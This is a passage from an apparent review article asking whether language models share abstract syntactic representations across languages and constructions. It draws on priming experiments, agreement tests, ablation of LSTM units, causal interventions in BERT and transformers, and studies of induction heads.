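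The researchers also rewrote seven languages, including Greek, Russian and Japanese, in Latin letters and trained new models, and translated primes then corrected more mistakes. Languages with the same alphabet can share word pieces, and translations between them usually keep names unchanged, so some of the apparent influence of one grammar on another may come from spelling.

Issam and colleagues tested agreement sentences in ten languages and found priming in both directions, again with larger effects when the target was English. Their filtering makes stray English a less likely explanation, although the English and non-English test sentences came from different collections.

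### How much grammar do the languages share?

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that multilingual models have abstract grammatical representations that are shared across languages and influence what the models write. The evidence for sharing is now fairly good, at least for Dutch and English. If a model instead had separate structures for each language and only associated them, it would need to learn the association from text in which the two languages appear together. In the 2025 experiment, every training sequence contained only one language, so apart from stray text, no model had practice in continuing a Dutch passage in English. Each model could still learn that structures tend to recur within a text. For this tendency to carry over from a Dutch prime to an English target, the model's representations of the structure in the two languages must have something in common.

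That common element need not be a phrase. Word-for-word parallels such as the Dutch and English datives could prime each other through word classes or through the order of giver, gift and recipient. The Greek passive is more informative because its sequence of word classes differs from the English one. Greek expresses "The thief is kicked by the athlete" as "the thief", a single verb with a passive ending, "by" and "the athlete", with no separate word for "is". The two alphabets also share almost no word pieces, yet priming from Greek to English appeared in all five XGLM models and in the bilingual models that received a mix. A model that could match only complete sequences of word classes would not have shown this priming. But both languages name the person affected first and introduce the agent with a preposition, and either similarity could be enough. Ziegler and colleagues found that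 passive priming in people, too, seems to depend on "by".

So the models' representations are abstract in that they do not depend on particular words, but there is no comparable evidence that they contain nested phrases. A test that separates these two properties would use languages in which equivalent structures have different word orders. Mandarin passives, for example, put the agent before the verb. Experiments on people have found priming between languages despite such differences, though not in every case. Michaelov and colleagues tested Mandarin only with Mandarin primes, and the Chinese-English translation experiment cannot answer the question.

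A test could also use Dutch primes and include the comparison that Prime-LM lacks. If a model represents Dutch and English phrase structure in the same way, the Dutch for "The nurse read the letter from the mayor" should prime English prepositional datives less than a true Dutch prepositional dative does.

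## Do other methods find shared syntactic representations inside models?

Priming experiments infer what a model represents from changes in its output, but surface cues can explain many of those changes. Researchers have also tested models on choices that depend on the structure of a single sentence, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, so resemblance between sentences plays no part. And they have changed the numbers inside a network as it processes a sentence to find which ones affect its predictions.

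### Agreement in nonsense sentences

Kodner and Gupta suggested using nonsense sentences to build tests that a model without syntax would fail. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) had already built such a test for agreement in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They collected sentences in four languages in which at least three words separate two words that must agree in number. They then replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same class and form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". A model passed this item if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find".

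Their LSTMs learned from about 80 million words of Wikipedia in each language. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Language | More frequent form, nonsense | Counts of five-word sequences, nonsense | LSTM limited to five words, nonsense | Full LSTM, nonsense | Full LSTM, original sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.5 | 43.4 | 58.2 | 74.1 | 81.0 |
| Italian | 54.1 | 52.8 | 78.0 | 85.5 | 92.1 |
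| Hebrew | 63.1 | 61.7 | 77.5 | 80.8 | 94.7 |
| Russian | 54.0 | 56.8 | 85.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |

The counting model, which resembles the one Kodner and Gupta used, did about as well on nonsense sentences as always picking the more frequent form, which is the kind of failure they had asked for. The LSTM with a five-word window is a tougher baseline because it can treat similar words alike. It came within about three points of the full LSTM in Hebrew and Russian, so much of the accuracy in those languages may come from nearby words, such as an adjective that shows the same number as the noun. The full LSTM's lead was largest in English, at 16 points, but the English test had only 41 original sentences and two constructions. On the construction closest to the 2019 priming materials, agreement across an embedded clause, English accuracy fell from 89.6% on the original sentences to 68.7% on the nonsense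 versions.

A drop like this does not by itself show that a system lacks syntax. Italian speakers chose the right form in 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonsense ones, a drop nearly as large as the Italian LSTM's.

### Two units that remember a subject's number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM released by Gulordava and colleagues, which has two layers of 650 units. They set one unit at a time to zero (ablation) and tested the network on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets the guy". When the subject was singular and the noun between it and the verb was plural, the intact network chose the right verb form 87.2% of the time. Without unit 988, it did so 54.2% of the time, close to chance. When the subject was plural and the noun in between was singular, removing unit 776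 cut accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%. No other single unit had such a consistent effect.

An LSTM unit updates its memory C at each word t:

C(t) = f(t) × C(t−1) + i(t) × C̃(t)

Here C̃ is the new content, and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old content the unit keeps and how much new content it adds. To carry "singular" from "boy" to "greets", a unit must hold f near 1 and i near 0 during "near the cars", which both number units roughly do.

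A third unit, 1150, seems to control the timing. Its activity builds up after the subject and drops abruptly after the main verb, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its exceptionally strong connections to the two number units push f up and i down until the main verb arrives.

This is closer to hierarchical syntax than a grouping of sentence types, because a system that only classifies sentences would not have to distinguish the main verb from a verb inside a relative clause. The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct than the evidence for the number units. Removing it alone did not reduce accuracy to chance, although removing it together with the other units that track the depth of the parse tree lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun. Lakretz and colleagues also left relative clauses out of their ablation tests. A unit that marks only whether the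 main verb is still to come represents much less structure than a full parse tree.

Researchers have since found comparable specialisation in transformers. The review *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons supports agreement in GPT-2 and two other model families, and that some attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier words to later ones, specialise in relations such as subject or object. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) finds that several kinds of agreement use the same units.

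### Editing a relative clause

Ablation can show that a network depends on a unit, but it is an imprecise way to find out what the unit encodes. Researchers can intervene more specifically by changing one piece of information in a model's internal state, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the output changes as a grammar would predict.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tests whether BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, uses information about relative clause boundaries to choose between singular and plural verbs. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the blank is outside the relative clause, so the verb must agree with "skater". If BERT uses this information, changing its internal state to mark the blank as inside the clause should make it lean towards "are", which agrees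 with "officers".

To find the marking, they ran sentences from the 2019 priming templates through BERT and trained simple classifiers to separate words inside a relative clause from words outside one. The words themselves could not give the answer away. For example, "liked the book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". Each of eight classifiers picks out one direction in the space of BERT's internal states. The state h of the blank can then be split into eight components along these directions and a remainder:

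h = h(rest) + h₁ + … + h₈

h(inside) = h(rest) + 4 × (±h₁ ± … ± h₈)

The signs are chosen so that every classifier labels the blank as inside a relative clause, and reversing them makes every classifier label it as outside. BERT then continues its computation from the edited state.

Before editing, BERT gave the wrong verb form an average probability of 8% when the two nouns differed in number. Marking the blank as inside the relative clause raised this by up to 14 percentage points. Marking it as outside lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. Among the sentences that BERT had got wrong before editing, marking the blank as outside lowered the error by up to 16 points. The edits made no significant difference when the two nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, and edits along random directions had only very small effects.

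The classifiers could read the marking from every layer of BERT, but only edits in the middle layers changed agreement in the predicted way. A classifier can therefore find information that the model does not use. This may also be why Agarwal and colleagues found that recovering a parse tree from a model did not predict the model's grammatical accuracy.

Directions learned from one type of relative clause also changed agreement across other types, though less strongly. So BERT marks relative clauses partly in a way the types share and partly in a way specific to each type. In 2019, Prasad and colleagues found no link between how strongly an LSTM grouped relative clauses and how well it handled agreement across them. The two results are compatible. The 2019 analysis compared 75 models with each other, and its measure of grouping also picked up function words such as "and", which don't help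 locate the end of a clause. The 2021 BERT experiment changed the relevant information within one model, which tests much more directly whether the model uses it. But BERT is a transformer that can use the words after the blank, so the experiment doesn't show that the LSTMs had a similar marking.

### One mechanism for all gaps?

The priming results left open whether LSTMs treat all gaps alike. Boguraev and colleagues found in 2025 that a gap signal often transfers between constructions in transformers. Take the sentence openings "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". After the first, a model should expect a full stop, and after the second an object such as "him". Call the model's internal states for the two openings s and b. The method learns a direction a and replaces b's value along a with that of s:

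b(new) = b + (a·s − a·b) a

Boguraev and colleagues learned a direction from one construction and applied it to the others. If that direction captures the gap, the model should now predict a full stop after "I know that the man liked".

Transfer was strongest into rare constructions that resemble common ones, such as "Who the man liked was". One proposed explanation is that common constructions appear often enough in training for a model to develop robust mechanisms for them, which it reuses for rarer ones. Relative clauses are an exception, because they are the most common of the seven constructions but a weak source of transfer. They are also the only ones that attach to a noun, which may set them apart. Transfer also depended on the words used. It was weaker between versions with "who" and "what", even within a single construction, although linguists do not think this choice affects the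 structure.

A learned direction can capture quirks of its training sentences. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found that results from this method varied considerably when they tested it on new vocabulary. They preferred activation patching, which involves no learning and copies the whole output of one component, such as an attention head, from one run of the model into another. In the smallest of the three Pythia models they tested (1 billion parameters), the same few heads in the middle layers contributed most to predicting a gap in all seven constructions, including relative clauses. These heads carry information from the word that signals the gap, such as "who", to the verb. Amplifying the relevant components made the models prefer grammatical sentences more often.

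As a comparison, Kumon and Yanaka patched sentences with eight contexts that allow words like "any" and "ever", which are normal after "no" or in questions but odd in most plain statements. They found no single mechanism common to all eight. The method therefore does not find a shared mechanism in every set of sentences, which makes the agreement across gap constructions more convincing.

They also followed the mechanism through training. Embedded questions such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" are about 15 times as frequent as constructions like "Who the man liked was". For embedded questions, patching the model's internal state was about as effective after 4,000 training steps as after all 143,000. For the rarer construction, the effect was still below its final level after 10,000 steps. This fits Desai and Nair's finding that sharing between gap constructions grows with training.

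In a one-clause sentence, a head could pass information about a "who" to the next verb without using phrase structure. Two-clause sentences, such as "I know who the boy said that the man liked", are a harder test because the gap comes after the second verb. In these, the signal that Boguraev and colleagues had learned from one-clause sentences lost much of its effect at the first verb and recovered only gradually, though at the second verb its effect was again clearly larger than in the control conditions. The different verbs in the two kinds of sentence may explain part of the drop. Even so, the evidence for a shared gap signal is much stronger than the evidence that nested structure controls it.

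### Agreement and gaps across languages

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) applied the learned-direction method to fifteen languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They tested subject-verb agreement ("The men near the cabinet are"), pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she") and gaps ("I know what she saw"). Not every language has all three. Chinese verbs, for instance, do not mark number.

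For each phenomenon, they learned a direction from one language and applied it to the others. In all four models, the direction changed predictions in the new language far more than it changed predictions for an unrelated phenomenon or the probabilities of random words. Transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts, so shared word pieces cannot fully explain it. They repeated the agreement and gap tests with new output words and got broadly similar results, which partly answers Kumon and Yanaka's worry.

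Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammars. In a regression, the coefficient for grammatical distance was negative at all nine sentence positions tested, from −0.32 to −1.04. Shared language family predicted transfer less well. The amount of training text in each language, which could be estimated for only one of the models, was a weak predictor for agreement and gaps. Languages that produced more transfer to others also tended to receive more, and these were generally the languages most similar to the rest. These last two correlations are suggestive at best, because each comparison included only seven to thirteen languages.

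These results make it more plausible that priming between languages reflects something the languages share inside the model and not just associations learned from translated text. But the studies of crosslingual priming mostly used datives, passives and possessives, none of which Boguraev and Nakai's team tested. The pronoun test also needs little syntax, since a name like "Mary" is enough to predict "she". The researchers propose checking whether the language pairs with the most transfer in models also show the strongest priming in bilinguals.

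### Choosing a word order in translation

Priming concerns the choice between two structures, and translation sometimes forces such a choice. French usually puts colour adjectives after the noun ("la voiture verte"), whereas Dutch puts them before it ("de groene auto"). *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) investigated where inside a model it settles on a word order. The researchers gave the model a prompt to translate "I saw the green car" into French, with the translation started as "J'ai vu la", so the next word should be the noun "voiture". Then, one layer at a time, they copied in the internal state from a prompt to translate "I saw the red chair" into Dutch.

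In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, copying an early layer did not change the prediction. Copying layer 14 made "verte" the most probable next word, so the model put the adjective first, as in Dutch, but was still writing in French about a green car. From layer 17 the prediction was "groene", the Dutch for "green", and from layer 19 it was "rode", the Dutch for "red". The model seems to determine word order before language, and language before content.

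The researchers tested this in three models on adjectives and nouns, the order of verb and object, and modal verbs. The sequence held in eight of the nine combinations of model and construction. In the ninth, Llama 3 on verbs and objects, order and language changed at the same layer. For adjectives and nouns, the table gives the largest average rise in the probability of a word that shares the listed properties with the copied prompt, and the layer where that rise occurred.

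| Model | Word order only | Word order and language | Order, language and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.02 (layer 7) | 0.12 (layer 12) | 0.23 (layer 19) |
| Aya Expanse, 8 billion | 0.10 (layer 11) | 0.52 (layer 19) | 0.65 (layer 31) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.09 (layer 14) | 0.21 (layer 16) | 0.55 (layer 25) |

The stage at which only the order has changed is therefore faint, and nearly absent in mGPT. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, the researchers traced it to a single attention head in each model, in layers 14 and 15. Copying that head's output raised the probability of words in the new order to as much as three to five times the average for heads in the same layer.

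They then replaced the head's output with its average over translations into a third language. If that language had the same word order as the original target language, the predictions changed little. If it had a different order, they shifted towards the other word class, without favouring words of the third language. The shifts were small, as expected from a single head, and were less clear in Aya Expanse.

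A head that responds to word order and largely ignores the language could plausibly contribute to crosslingual priming. It would not show that the model builds phrases, because the head makes either a noun or an adjective more likely as the next word, and a system that tracked only sequences of word classes could do the same. The choice of word order also differs from the choice in priming experiments, because the target language determines the order in translation, whereas English allows both dative constructions.

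### Induction heads and repeated patterns

None of these interventions involved a prime. The most obvious candidate mechanism for priming by context is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word piece and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned San Antonio, an induction head makes "Antonio" more likely the next time "San" appears. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova found that removing a small share of these heads from models with 8 and 20 billion parameters cut performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32% and left the models with little benefit from worked examples in language tasks.

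Induction heads could explain part of the extra priming from repeated words. If a double object prime contains "the lady the pot", an induction head will make "the" more likely after "lady" in the target. After a prepositional prime, it will make "to" more likely instead. But a head that matches exact word pieces has nothing to match in Prime-LM's core datives, because the prime and target share no words.

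Some induction heads do more than copy. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested three Qwen2.5 models on sequences of random word pieces. With letters standing for the pieces, a sequence might repeat the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" in random order. What follows "c" is "a" inside the second chunk but "b" inside the third, so a head that attends to every earlier successor of "c" cannot predict the next piece. In a harder version, the chunks formed larger chunks with a fixed internal order.

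All three models learned to predict the sequences from context alone. Saanum and colleagues found that induction heads in the later layers gradually came to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk, while earlier induction heads did not. Removing all induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and severely hurt the largest model's, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

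They propose that the later heads depend on other heads that carry forward information about the preceding pieces. To test this in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, they removed one such head, which attends to the piece immediately before the current one. An induction head in the next layer still attended to successors but almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right chunk.

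"Hierarchical" here means chunks within chunks, and each chunk contains the same pieces whenever it recurs. The circuit finds the right earlier copy by comparing what came before each one. Phrases in a language vary in length and wording, so this circuit alone would not let "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" prime "The professor sent the tea to the band".

For that, a model would need to continue a pattern of categories instead of words. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention heads that do something similar in puzzles with patterns like A B A. Given "pen cup pen" and "sky dog sky", a model should continue "tree fish" with "tree". Some heads convert each word into a variable, A or B, according to its role in the pattern. "Symbolic induction heads" in later layers predict the next variable, and other heads turn it back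 into a word. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found that transformers trained from scratch on such a task also developed heads that convert words into variables.

The variables in these puzzles record only which words are the same. If they could also stand for categories such as "recipient" or "noun phrase", the same arrangement would produce priming without shared words, but this is a conjecture. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a type of induction head that also goes beyond exact copying. It copies whole words by meaning and supports word-by-word translation. Heads like these might contribute to the stronger priming that Sinclair and colleagues found with similar words, but they copy content rather than structure.

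### Tracing priming itself

No published study appears to have traced structural priming to particular attention heads. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) come closest in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, which located priming in the internal states of three Llama models at the verb of a dative sentence. They gave the model several primes with the same verb and structure, followed by a target with that verb, and recorded its internal state at the target's verb. They averaged ten such recordings to make a steering vector, then added it to the model's state at the verb of a new sentence, which had a different verb and no prime before it.

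In the 40-layer Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters, vectors from layer 10 did not reliably work. From layer 15 onwards, vectors from prepositional object (PO) primes made the PO version of the new sentence more probable for all 22 verbs tested, and vectors from double object (DO) primes made it less probable. For a given verb, the two kinds of vector differ only because of the primes' structure, so the information the primes leave at the verb is enough to shift the choice between datives. The study doesn't identify which attention heads put that information there, or settle whether the vector encodes a phrase structure or something simpler, such as whether a person or a thing comes next.

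Zhou and colleagues also found each verb's preference for one structure in the vectors. When they edited this preference to the opposite value, the relation between a prime verb's preference and the size of the shift reversed. When they gave all the verbs the same extreme preference, the differences between verbs disappeared. Since they had recorded the vectors at the prime's verb, some of this information may come from that word and not from the primes.

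The unedited vectors did not reproduce the inverse frequency effect. Vectors from verbs that prefer the PO raised the probability of PO sentences more than vectors from verbs that prefer the DO, which is the opposite of the effect. The vectors do contain a signal of how far the prime departed from expectations, but it shifted the output roughly as learning from error would only when it was changed by hand. The same Llama-2 model shows the inverse frequency effect when real primes are in its context, so the effect probably depends on something that a vector added at one word leaves out, perhaps on the model attending to the prime again as it processes the rest of the target.
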